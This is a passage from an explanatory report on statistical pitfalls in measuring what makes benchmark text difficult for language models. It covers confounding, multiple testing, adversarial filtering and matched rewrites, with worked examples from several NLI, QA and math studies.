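| From memory | 240 of 400 right (60%) | 50 of 100 right (50%) |
| All questions | 335 of 500 right (67%) | 410 of 500 right (82%) |

The model scores 15 points higher on long questions than on short ones overall, but it scores lower on long questions when those with a passage and those without are compared separately. The passage is the confounder, because it makes questions easier and mostly accompanies long ones. One remedy is to compute what the accuracies would be if half the questions of each length had a passage. They would be 77.5% for short questions and 70% for long ones, so accuracy falls with length after this adjustment.

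Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Simpson described it in 1951, although Pearson and Yule had mentioned similar effects about 50 years earlier, according to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025). In a typical example from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a drug appears to help when all patients are combined but is harmful within each age group. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists two milder forms. In one, the combined data show an association that is absent from every subgroup. In the other, the association is stronger or weaker in the combined data than in any subgroup. Both forms are harder to notice in a difficulty probe, because the trend may still go in the expected direction.

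A large effect of this kind appears in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026), which tested whether statistics of a model's activations could predict which NLI samples in 15 African languages would benefit from a larger model. One statistic measured how much the activations for a sample's words varied in direction. Its correlation with the gain in the correct label's probability was 0.296 over all 9,000 samples but averaged only 0.061 within languages. About 76% of the statistic's variance lay between languages, so it mostly reflected which language a sample was in. Another statistic's correlation with whether the larger model corrected the answer was 0.050 over all samples and −0.027 within languages, though the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

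These statistics come from activations, but an index of wording computed over several datasets can mislead in the same way. Ogunade recommends reporting the share of variance between groups alongside any pooled correlation. For an index, that share is the variance of the group averages, weighted by group size, divided by the total variance.

### Medical decisions in discharge summaries

Elgaar and Amiri applied such a control in their 2026 clinical study. Annotators had given each medical decision a category, such as "drug-related" or "advice and precaution". The RoBERTa model was trained on 350 discharge summaries, which doctors write when patients leave hospital, and the analysis covers 6,851 decisions in 53 other summaries. A decision counted as found only if the model predicted the right category and exactly the right words. The score is recall, the share of annotated decisions the model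 found, so false alarms don't affect it.

The seven indices were the Flesch-Kincaid grade, syllables per word, the shares of proper nouns, stopwords and pronouns, and the presence of hedging words ("possible", "likely") and of negation ("denies", "without"). Ties in the stopword share reduced its bins to three, with 4,114, 1,624 and 1,113 decisions, so at least two fifths of the decisions must have had no stopwords. Recall was 58% in the first bin and 24% in the last, and the overall recall of 48% implies a little under 40% in the middle bin.

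Category could explain this trend. Drug-related decisions are often fragments with few stopwords, and the model found 54.5% of them. Decisions about contacting someone have more stopwords, and it found 27.5%. Elgaar and Amiri therefore fitted a logistic regression with a separate constant for each category:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α*ₖ + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ*z*ⱼ

Here *p* is the probability that the model finds a decision, *α*ₖ is the constant for category *k*, and *z*ⱼ is the standardised value of index *j*. The constants account for the average differences between categories, so each *β* depends on comparisons between decisions in the same category.

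| Index | Recall at low and high values | Coefficient with category controlled | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of stopwords | 58% and 24% | −0.556 | −0.656 to −0.471 |
| Share of proper nouns | 43% and 61% | 0.051 | −0.039 to 0.144 |
| Hedging (absent, present) | 48% and 37% | −0.039 | −0.103 to 0.020 |
| Negation (absent, present) | 49% and 40% | 0.058 | −0.026 to 0.152 |

The stopword effect remains large. If the model has a 50% chance of finding a decision, one more standard deviation of stopwords lowers that chance to 36%. The intervals for the other three indices include zero.

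A substantial effect of hedging is still possible, although the regression's interval includes zero. Only 8% of the decisions contain a hedging word, so a standard deviation is about 0.27, and the estimated difference between hedged and unhedged decisions is −0.039/0.27, or −0.15 in log-odds, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.07. The uncontrolled gap of 11 points corresponds to −0.45, so the regression accounts for much of it. The evidence on negation is clearer, because the uncontrolled gap of −0.37 is well outside the controlled interval of −0.08 to 0.46.

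These effects may have disappeared because the regression also controls for the share of stopwords, rather than because it controls for category. The stopword list shares "if", "may", "might" and "perhaps" with the hedging list, and "no", "not" and "without" with the negation list. Controlling for stopwords therefore removes some of what the hedging and negation indices are meant to measure. A regression with only category and hedging would show how much of the hedging effect category explains.

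The number of words in a decision is a more serious omission from the controls. Elgaar and Amiri point out that long instructions full of connecting words will score higher on stopwords than short fragments. A long decision also gives the model more places to start or stop wrongly, and one wrong word at either end counts as a miss. The regression partly controls for length when a decision is a single sentence, because the Flesch-Kincaid grade includes words per sentence, but it doesn't control for the number of sentences.

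Lenient scoring accepts a prediction of the right category if the words it shares with the marked decision make up at least half of the words in either. For example, a prediction that omits the last two words of a 12-word instruction scores 10/12 and passes. This rule raises overall recall to 71% and reduces the stopword gap from 34 points to 12, so boundaries matter a great deal. But the regression used only exact matches, so its coefficient of −0.556 may largely reflect the difficulty of marking where long decisions begin and end. Repeating the regression with lenient matches, controlling for the number of words, would test this.

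The results by category also cast doubt on Elgaar and Amiri's claim that narrative text, which is common in "advice and precaution" decisions, is a consistent blind spot. They suggest extra checks on that category, but the model found 47.8% of those decisions, almost exactly the overall average and the third-best result of the nine categories. It did much worse on test results (27.6%), contacts (27.5%) and procedures (33.3%). Advice decisions have many stopwords, but something else about them must make them easier to find. A hospital that used the stopword trend to decide which categories to check would overlook those where the model does worse.

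### Questions put to GPT-4o

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied which features of a question are associated with hallucinations (plausible but false answers) in GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They used a much more varied collection of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, some with a list of possible answers, and some with neither.

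They had GPT-4o write six paraphrases of each question and answer each paraphrase. A question was "safe" if none of the six answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. To score an answer, they gave a weight of 0.6 to another language model's yes-or-no verdict and a combined 0.4 to two measures of textual similarity, with a threshold of 0.5. The verdict alone always decides the result, because its weight exceeds the threshold and the similarity measures can add at most 0.4.

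GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether it was specific or answerable and whether it had several subordinate clauses. Software measured each question's length, number of clauses and two properties of its sentence structure.

Longer questions looked safer overall, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between length and risk. When Watson and colleagues plotted the three formats separately, risk rose sharply with length for open-ended questions and stayed low and fairly flat for questions with a passage. Risk also differed greatly by format. Only 8% of the questions with a passage were risky, compared with 23% of the multiple-choice questions and 44.5% of the open-ended ones. The overall correlation probably has the same explanation as in the invented example above, especially if the token count includes the passage. Watson and colleagues say they are interested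 in the combined length of question and context, but do not specify what the count covers.

Whether complex syntax appears to harm or help GPT-4o depends on how it is measured. A yes-or-no label for several subordinate clauses is associated with higher risk (a coefficient of 0.568), while the number of clauses is associated with lower risk (−0.262). Their separate correlations with risk also have opposite signs (0.155 and −0.272), so the difference isn't caused by fitting both features together. The number of clauses is closely related to length, so it may indicate a question with plenty of context, whereas the label describes a convoluted question.

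Watson and colleagues used dataset and format effects to control for such differences. Their model of the three risk levels is

log(Pr(*Y* > *k*) / Pr(*Y* ≤ *k*)) = Σⱼ *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *α*(dataset) + *γ*(format) − *τ*ₖ

where *Y* is 0, 1 or 2 for safe, borderline or risky, and *τ*ₖ is the cutoff between two levels. The terms *α* and *γ* do the same job as the category constants in the clinical study. However, the coefficients quoted above, and the one for length (−0.212), come from a version without *α* and *γ*. That version can't distinguish a protective effect of length from the effect of having a passage, so the suggestion that longer questions supply helpful context has little support.

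The main coefficients also kept their signs in 16 refits of the model, each leaving out one combination of dataset and format, so no single dataset produced the results. The refits do not test for confounding, because a confounder present in most of the datasets will affect every refit.

Their other control estimates each question's propensity, the probability that it has a particular feature given its other features, its dataset and its format. It then weights questions with the feature by the inverse of this probability, and questions without it by the inverse of the probability of lacking it. If a question had a 20% chance of containing several subordinate clauses and does contain them, it counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. A question with the same 20% chance that doesn't contain them counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighting makes the two groups similar in their other features, datasets and formats.

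This works only if similar questions exist both with and without the feature, so Watson and colleagues checked how many questions had a propensity between 5% and 95%.

| Feature | Questions with propensity of 5–95% | Change in the chance of a risky result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several subordinate clauses | 97% | +10.3 points |
| Lack of specificity | 81% | +21.2 points |
| Answerability | 34% | Not estimated |
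| Clear intention | 23% | Not estimated |

Grouping questions by propensity instead of weighting them gave similar changes, 8.3 and 19.9 points. Answerability had the largest coefficient in the study (−1.106), but about 93% of the questions were answerable, and the rest differed too much from them for a fair comparison. The label is also a doubtful measure of wording, because GPT-4o assigned it and may be more likely to label questions answerable when it can answer them correctly.

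The 10-point figure for subordinate clauses is the best evidence in the study that syntax matters, because it adjusts for dataset, format and the other 16 features. But the propensities were estimated without length. Open-ended questions become riskier as they get longer, and extra clauses make a question longer, so some of the 10 points may be due to length.

### Math problems and the number of tests

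A researcher can also control for the task by comparing only samples that share it. Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024), in *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, did this with GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They asked four models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, to solve each problem five times. The models solved between 36% and 64% of the test problems on average. Current models are far stronger, so the study is now useful for its method.

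Long problems tend to need more calculation, which would confound any link between length and difficulty. Srivatsa and Kochmar therefore sorted the 7,473 training problems into 100 clusters with similar mathematical features, such as the number of additions and the variety of operations. Within each cluster, they correlated success with nine linguistic features. They report five "notable" correlations from four clusters and conclude that longer, more deeply nested problems with rarer words are harder even when the mathematics is nearly the same.

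Nine features in 100 clusters make 900 possible correlations. All five reported correlations have a *p*-value below 0.001, so chance would produce one that strong less than once in a thousand tests. In 900 tests, we would expect about one such result even if wording had no effect. If the four models were tested separately, we would expect three or four among 3,600 correlations. Two of the five are also nearly the same finding, since they relate success to the number of tokens and the number of words in the same cluster.

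The sizes of the correlations are suspicious too. A correlation has to be very strong to reach *p* < 0.001 in a small cluster, and each reported value is only slightly above the minimum:

| Problems in the cluster | Feature | Reported correlation | Weakest that reaches *p* < 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | Rarity of words | −0.82 | about −0.78 |
| 27 | Depth of sentence structure | −0.64 | about −0.60 |
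| 51 | Flesch-Kincaid grade | −0.51 | about −0.45 |
| 62 | Length in tokens and in words | −0.42 and −0.43 | about −0.41 |

Searching many clusters and keeping whatever passed the threshold would produce this pattern. A real effect might still exist, but it would typically be much smaller than these figures.

The usual remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so 900 tests at the 5% level require a *p*-value below 0.000056. None of the five correlations meets this threshold. Holm's method is a little less strict. It applies the same threshold to the smallest *p*-value, then divides 5% by 899 for the next smallest, by 898 for the one after that, and so on, stopping at the first failure. None of the five would pass Holm's method either. Ogunade used it for 27 activation statistics, and some associations passed easily because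 they were consistent over thousands of samples.

Using the results from all 100 clusters would be more informative. For each feature, one could average the cluster correlations after applying the transformation ½ log((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), weighting each cluster of *n* problems by *n* − 3. With 7,473 problems, the average would have a standard error of about 0.012, so even an average correlation of −0.05 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. A weak effect that appeared in most clusters would be much better evidence than a correlation of −0.82 in a cluster of 14 problems.

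Searching for a cutoff causes a similar problem. For each feature, Srivatsa and Kochmar tried evenly spaced thresholds, chose the one with the largest difference in success between the two sides, and then tested that difference for significance. Because the test does not account for the search, the results overstate both the difference and its certainty. The search also tends to pick cutoffs that separate small groups at the extremes. Problems average 46 words, but the chosen cutoffs were between 91 and 116 words for three models and for the combined results, and about 20 words for Mistral-7B. Srivatsa and Kochmar took the low cutoff as a clue to Mistral's errors, but it could simply reflect a few unusual problems. Choosing the cutoff on the training problems and testing it on the 1,319 test problems would avoid overstating the result.

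General claims can also be checked on new data. After studying activations from two models, Ogunade suspected that pooling exaggerates a correlation more when the statistic varies more between languages, and added a third model to test this. Across all 27 statistics, the exaggeration correlated with the variation between languages at 0.415 (*p* = 0.032). But the correlation was 0.92 in one model and 0.13 in each of the other two, so Ogunade abandoned the claim.

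### Confounders that no one measured

Regression, weighting and clustering can only adjust for what the researcher has recorded. Researchers often don't record one confounder, whether the model saw the test during training. Ogunade compared AfriXNLI, the translated NLI dataset used in the study, with its source, XNLI, and found 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 distinct English pairs word for word in XNLI's evaluation data. A model trained on XNLI got every English test sample right, but only 52.3% of the samples in the 15 African languages. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the model had seen the English answers.

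If an analysis had mixed these samples, any index that differed between English and the other languages would have appeared to predict accuracy. Even within English, a memorised sample would look easy whatever its wording. Ogunade excluded English, French and Swahili, which both datasets include. When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, a researcher often can't make this check and may have to write new samples.

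Experiments that edit the text control for many unmeasured confounders because they compare each sample with a rewritten version of itself. Srivatsa and Kochmar called for paraphrases with controlled linguistic features.

### When the right answers differ between bins

Trends can also arise because the right answer is more often "neutral" in one bin than another. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert tagged all 3,200 ANLI validation pairs with the kinds of reasoning they require. In the first round, 54% of the pairs that needed outside knowledge or judgements of plausibility were neutral, compared with 17% of those that depended on numbers. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 54% on the first group and 17% on the second. An index related to the use of numbers could show a steep trend for the same reason.

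A model's general preference for one answer can affect accuracy comparisons between bins even when the whole test has equal numbers of each label, because the proportions can still differ between bins. Using class-balanced accuracy within each bin, or a regression that includes the right label, removes this effect.

Neither helps when the wording itself predicts the label. For example, Nie and colleagues note that contradictions might contain more negation. They trained a RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, and it scored 46.3% on ANLI's second round, where a model given both premises and hypotheses scored 48.9%. If accuracy is higher on hypotheses with "not", the model may handle negation well, or it may have learned that "not" usually signals the label "contradiction". A statistical control cannot distinguish these explanations when the word and the label nearly always occur together.

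### Test sets filtered against a model

ANLI has a further problem because its validation and test sets include only pairs that fooled a model. In the first round, the BERT model that annotators had to fool scores 0% on the resulting test set, so a difficulty probe of that model would show zero accuracy at every value of every index. In the later rounds, annotators faced several RoBERTa models in rotation, and RoBERTa models trained on the same data scored 19.3% and 20.4%, well below chance.

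Filtering can look like an effect of topic or style. Williams and colleagues measured the average probability that the third-round RoBERTa gave to the right label. It was 0.55 for pairs based on Wikipedia and between 0.22 and 0.26 for news, fiction and other genres. Wikipedia seems much easier, but about 2,000 of the 2,200 Wikipedia pairs come from the first two rounds, in which annotators were trying to fool other models. The third-round RoBERTa's average was about 0.71 on the first round and 0.45 on the second. If the 200 Wikipedia pairs from the third round were as hard as the other genres, at about 0.24, the overall average for Wikipedia would be

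(1,000 × 0.71 + 1,000 × 0.45 + 200 × 0.24) / 2,200 = 0.55

The filtering can therefore explain the whole difference. Any index that distinguishes encyclopedia entries from news or fiction would show a trend in the combined ANLI data, so the results need to be separated by round before they are interpreted.

Filtering also creates associations within a round, so separating the rounds is not enough. For example, annotators might write 1,000 pairs: 250 with only unusual wording, 250 with only a hard inference, 250 with both difficulties, and 250 with neither. The model might fail on 10% of the pairs with neither difficulty, 40% of those with one, and 60% of those with both.

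| | Pairs written | Pairs that fool the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither difficulty | 250 | 25 |
| Unusual wording only | 250 | 100 |
| Hard inference only | 250 | 100 |
| Both | 250 | 150 |

Among the remaining pairs, 60% of those with unusual wording need a hard inference (150 of 250), compared with 80% of those with ordinary wording (100 of 125). Unusual wording and hard inferences were unrelated when the annotators wrote the pairs. Selection made them negatively related, an effect known as Berkson's paradox, because a pair with ordinary wording usually had to be hard in another way to be kept.

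Suppose a new model is unaffected by wording and gets 90% of the easy inferences and 40% of the hard ones right. It will score 60% on the pairs with unusual wording and 50% on the others. On the plot, unusual wording will seem to help the model, although it has no effect. Filtering can distort the results even for a model that was not used to select the pairs.

The distortion is usually worst for the model that did the filtering. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, removing the samples that were easy for that model. Almost every model fell in the rankings when the filtering had used the same pretrained model. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models trained on other NLI data scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-large did markedly worse.

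Filtering with stronger models also left more samples on which human annotators had disagreed about the label. The remaining samples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If long sentences are more often ambiguous, accuracy on the filtered data will fall as sentences get longer, even for a model that processes long sentences well.

Controlling for the type of inference would reduce the distortion, but Williams and colleagues spent several hundred hours tagging it, and a second expert agreed with only 75% of their decisions about the more detailed tags. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against using the model that filtered a dataset to measure that dataset's difficulty.

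The most direct remedy is to include pairs that did not fool the model. Fewer than one in ten of the pairs that Nie and colleagues collected were confirmed to have fooled it, so the validation set is a small and unusual part of what the annotators wrote. A researcher could hold out some of the training pairs that the model got right, have people check their labels, and see whether the trend with verb variation appears there too.

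## How rewriting a text tests for cause

The sentence "She said he left and said she stayed" has a verb variation of 0.75. Replacing the second "said" with "claimed" raises it to 1. If the sentence is an NLI premise and the hypothesis is "She said that he left", the right answer is entailment with either verb. A researcher can make a change like this in several hundred premises and give a model both versions of each. If varied verbs make a text harder for the model, the model should make more errors on the rewritten versions.

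Suppose that, out of *n* pairs, the model is right on the original and wrong on the rewrite in *b* pairs, and the reverse in *c* pairs. The drop in accuracy and its standard error are

drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 300 pairs, *b* = 30 and *c* = 12, accuracy drops by 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10.

In a good matched pair, both versions have the same topic, source, required inference and right answer, so a difference in accuracy must come from the rewriting. Researchers don't have to record these factors first, as they would for a statistical control.

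### How a rewrite can go wrong

That conclusion fails if the rewrite changes the meaning. "Claimed" suggests doubt about whether she stayed, which could change the right answer for some hypotheses. If the original answer is no longer right for 5% of the rewrites and the model is marked wrong on all of them, a model with 90% accuracy drops by 4.5 points even if complexity has no effect.

Rewriting a text also tends to change several indices at once. The new verb raises the type-token ratio from 0.75 to 0.88, but it is also much less common than the verb it replaces, so either change could cause a drop. A third version, "She claimed he left and claimed she stayed", would help separate the two explanations because it has the rarer verb without the added variation.

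Changes in sentence structure are harder to isolate. Turning "The dog bit the man" into "The man was bitten by the dog" also adds two words and raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade from −1.8 to 0.6. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses narrow prompts for such rewrites. One allows only a switch between active and passive, and another allows only a change to the form "It was the dog that bit the man". The study measures a model's stance, not its accuracy, but the same prompts would suit a difficulty probe.

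Another problem is that if the model saw a benchmark question during training, any rewrite makes the question less familiar, so accuracy can fall even when the new wording is simpler. Accuracy can also rise, as in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), where rewriting benchmark questions raised it by 13 points on average.

Finally, the choice of samples can bias the comparison. ANLI's validation pairs are all ones that a model misclassified, in some cases probably because of their exact wording, so almost any rewrite would raise that model's accuracy on them. The researcher can avoid this bias only by choosing samples without regard to the model's errors.

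### Why a drop under paraphrase is not enough

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two models of about 7 billion parameters on paraphrased questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options unchanged.

| Model answering | Questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy on paraphrases | Reported drop |
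| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 challenging | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 300 easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 299 challenging | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Navarro Carranza suggests that the models had partly memorised the questions or relied on their exact wording. Some of the drop may come from bad paraphrases. The automatic checks tested only that a paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough, and manual inspection found some that added or left out information.

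Even if the paraphrases were perfect, the drop would not show that complexity was the cause, because the experiment did not measure complexity. A paraphrase could change "Which gas do plants take in to make food?" to "To make food, plants take in which gas?" The second version has one word fewer, one verb fewer and a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade, so a model that failed only on that version would be failing on the simpler text.

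A better experiment would compare two paraphrases of each question, one as complex as the original and one more complex. Both are new to the model, and the same program can write both. If accuracy is 90% on the originals, 84% on the equally complex paraphrases and 82% on the more complex ones, only the 2-point drop between the paraphrases is evidence about complexity. Detecting an effect this small takes many questions. If the model gets one paraphrase right and the other wrong for a tenth of the questions, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.6 points with 300 questions and about ±2 points with 1,000.

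Variants also reveal errors that current models make despite high scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions. The best five scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout, so they aren't pure paraphrases.

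### Rewriting for reading level and sentence structure

*Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on reading level. It used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 5,000 questions from each of four datasets, each in three ways, so that the Flesch Reading Ease score fell while the right answer stayed the same. For example, a question about who stars in "the new movie the post" became one about which "individuals have been cast in leading roles" in an "upcoming cinematic production". The score falls from about 104 to 37, but the number of words also doubles from 8 to 16. The meaning shifts slightly too, because a "new" movie may already be out and an "upcoming" one is not.

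Nine open models from 2024 then answered the questions with five passages supplied by a search system. Cao and colleagues also made other questions more polite or less formal, which gives a useful comparison. The percentages below are relative, so an 18% drop from 54% accuracy is about 10 percentage points.

| Type of rewrite | Average tokens added | PopQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | EntityQuestions |
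| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less readable | 5.2 | 18.2% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| More polite | 7.3 | 8.6% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Less formal | 13.7 | 11.9% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 7.3% |

The less readable rewrites lowered performance the most on three of the four datasets, although they added the fewest words. Added length or unfamiliar wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. The comparison is a little rough because each type of rewrite was tested on a different set of questions.

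Lost meaning could still explain a large part of the drop in accuracy. In a manual check of 250 questions covering all the types of rewrite, including some with typing errors, 94.7% kept the original answer, but only 86.7% did for the worst type. If that was the less readable type, changed answers alone could lower accuracy by up to 13%. The search system can also lower accuracy, because a model can't use a passage that the search missed. Averaged over all types of rewrite, accuracy on PopQA fell by 22.5% with search and by 10.8% without it, and only the second figure measures the language models alone.

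The experiment also shows that telling a model to hold a property fixed doesn't ensure that it will. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reuses a prompt from Cao and colleagues that sets a maximum Flesch score and tells the model to keep the length within 10%. The less readable questions were still five tokens longer on average, far more than 10% of a short question. So a researcher has to compute the indices for every rewrite and discard any rewrite that misses its targets.

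Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, worked in the opposite direction, making failed math problems easier to parse. For each problem that a model got wrong, they found one with a similar sentence structure that the model had got right. Llama 3 8B then rewrote the failed problem in the style of the solved one. Across five models and four datasets, the answers corrected by this rewriting added 0.5 to 15.5 points to accuracy.

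These gains are hard to interpret because Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the problems the model had failed, so rewriting could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the GSM8K math problems, Llama 3 8B solved about 995 of 1,319 before any rewriting, and rewriting corrected another 103. If the same kind of rewriting had spoiled one in ten of the 995, there would have been almost no net gain. A loss of that size is quite possible, since paraphrasing reduced the number of right answers from Navarro Carranza's models by a net 7% to 12%. An appendix to *Syntactic Blind Spots* describes a fairer test, which would rewrite all the complex problems whether or not the model had solved them, but Williamson and colleagues did not have time to run it.

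The rewriting model, Llama 3 8B, may also have partly solved the problems, since a rewrite that sets out the quantities clearly can include part of the solution. On its own, Llama 3 8B solved 75% of the GSM8K problems, while Granite-7B, one of the models its rewrites helped, solved 24%.

Another problem is that Williamson and colleagues' complexity score depends on length, although they describe it as independent of length. The score draws on dependency locality theory, which attributes difficulty to the distance between grammatically related words, but one of its three parts is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", that count contributes 5 and the distance part only 0.2. For all five models, the GSM8K problems they failed had higher complexity scores, but that may have been only because those problems were longer.

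### Estimating difficulty from thousands of models

All these experiments measure difficulty by a few models' errors. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the one-parameter version, the probability that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

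where *θ*ᵢ is the test-taker's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing.

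*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to existing results from 5,000 language models on GSM8K and on WinoGrande, a test of filling a blank with one of two options, and from 3,811 models on a set of logic puzzles. With so many models, one model's peculiar weaknesses hardly affect the difficulty estimates, which ranged from −3.4 to 7.3 on GSM8K.

They then looked for explanations of the difficulties in four steps:

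1. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions, with their answers and difficulties, and had it propose properties that might explain the difference. Some prompts contained 20 hard and 20 easy questions, and others five pairs. For GSM8K, 60 rounds produced 376 proposals.
2. A language model merged or removed proposals with similar meanings, which left 233.
3. A smaller Gemini model judged whether each question had each property.
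4. They fitted a lasso to 100 random subsets of a separate group of questions and kept the properties that it selected most often. Forty remained for GSM8K.

The last step doesn't remove all overlap. The final list includes both "more than three distinct arithmetic operations" and "at least five distinct arithmetic operations". Here are some of the explanations, with results on test questions that played no part in finding or selecting them:

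| Dataset | Property of the question | Share of test questions | Added difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Intermediate results feed into later calculations | 51% | 1.50 |
| GSM8K | The solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.04 |
| GSM8K | The official answer is wrong | 1% | 3.70 |
| GSM8K | Complex sentences or events out of order | 0.5% | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | Five or seven objects to put in order, not three | 24% | 1.37 |
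| WinoGrande | The solver must infer an unstated intermediate step | 26% | 0.92 |

Increasing difficulty by 1.50 lowers a 50% chance of success to 18%. Together, the explanations accounted for 37% of the variance in difficulty on the GSM8K test questions, 58% on the logic puzzles and 9% on WinoGrande. A RoBERTa model trained to predict difficulty from the text accounted for 36% and 65% on the first two and failed on WinoGrande. Adding the explanations to RoBERTa raised its GSM8K result to 47%, so they contain information that RoBERTa alone had not captured.

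Most of the explanations concern the reasoning a question requires, not surface features such as length. A trend with length may therefore be due to the number of reasoning steps, the confounder that Srivatsa and Kochmar tried to remove by grouping similar problems.

Wording may still have an effect. The study could hardly test the explanation about complex sentences, which applied to only one of the 200 GSM8K test questions. Grade-school math problems are also plainly worded, so their syntax varies little. The same procedure might find more explanations about language on text as varied as ANLI's.

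### What happened when the questions changed

Cui and colleagues tested their explanations by editing 50 test questions from GSM8K and 50 from the logic puzzles. A language model added a property to each question or removed one, leaving the rest unchanged where possible. Two other models solved each edited question and rejected faulty ones.

In one problem, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes. The edit adds three shirts at $15 each, which raises the number of categories to four and the answer from $243 to $288. Another problem is made easier by reducing the number of dogs from four to three, which leaves the answer at 4 miles.

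The study used 17 small models for GSM8K and 16 for the logic puzzles, and measured average accuracy instead of IRT difficulty, because running thousands of models again would have cost too much.

| Edits | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits with the expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | 71% |
| GSM8K, easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | 92% |
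| Logic puzzles, harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | 78% |
| Logic puzzles, easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | 85% |

The effects also appeared in stronger models. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat's accuracy fell from 88% to 37% on the harder logic puzzles, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 43% to 94% on the easier GSM8K problems. Average accuracy also moved in the expected direction for every explanation tested.

The direction of the effects is well supported, but their sizes are less certain because the "before" results come from older test runs and the "after" results from new ones. A difference in prompts or scoring between the two would affect every comparison, but it could not by itself make harder edits lower accuracy and easier edits raise it. Checking the edited questions could also have raised accuracy, since some of the original GSM8K answers are wrong. That would make the easier edits look more effective and the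 harder ones less so, which may partly explain the gap between 32 points and 15.

These edits change the content of a question and often its answer, so they are not strictly matched rewrites. They provide good evidence that extra reasoning makes questions harder, but they can't isolate the effect of wording. The three shirts, for example, add words as well as a multiplication and an addition. To separate the effect of the added words from that of the added calculations, a researcher could reword the original problem to match the length of the edited one without adding a calculation, then test all three versions under the same conditions.

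## Whether text that is hard for people is hard for models

An extra multiplication makes a math problem harder for both people and models. It is less clear that long words or deeply nested sentences make text harder for both. Most linguistic indices measure features like these because their designers had human readers and learners in mind.

### Reasons for and against a shared difficulty

Models learn from text that people wrote for each other, so both people and models have few chances to learn words that writers seldom use. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that surprisal was the best predictor of how people read, which suggests that people slow down at words to which a language model gives a low probability. This supports the idea that what is hard for people overlaps with what is hard for models, but the evidence is about reading speed, and a reader who slows down may still answer questions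 correctly.

It is less certain that long dependencies, which are hard for people, are also hard for models. In "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased ate the cheese", a person has to remember the mouse while working through two other clauses. Most current language models are transformers, networks that can relate two distant words directly, so the distance between "mouse" and "ate" need not cause them the same difficulty. But people rarely write such sentences, so if a model misreads one, the cause could be a lack of examples to learn from rather than the distance.

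The argument that text hard for people is also hard for models is weakest for word length. Readability formulas count syllables because long words tend to be unfamiliar to people. They therefore rate "electricity" (five syllables) as harder than "ague" (two syllables), a rare old word for a fever, even though "electricity" probably appears far more often in a model's training data.

### Readability and a finance exam

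In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues gave 1,560 multiple-choice questions from mock Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams to GPT-4o and to o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. For each model, they compared the Flesch Reading Ease scores of the questions it got right and those it got wrong. They report that the medians "differ minimally" and conclude that plainly worded questions are no easier for the models.

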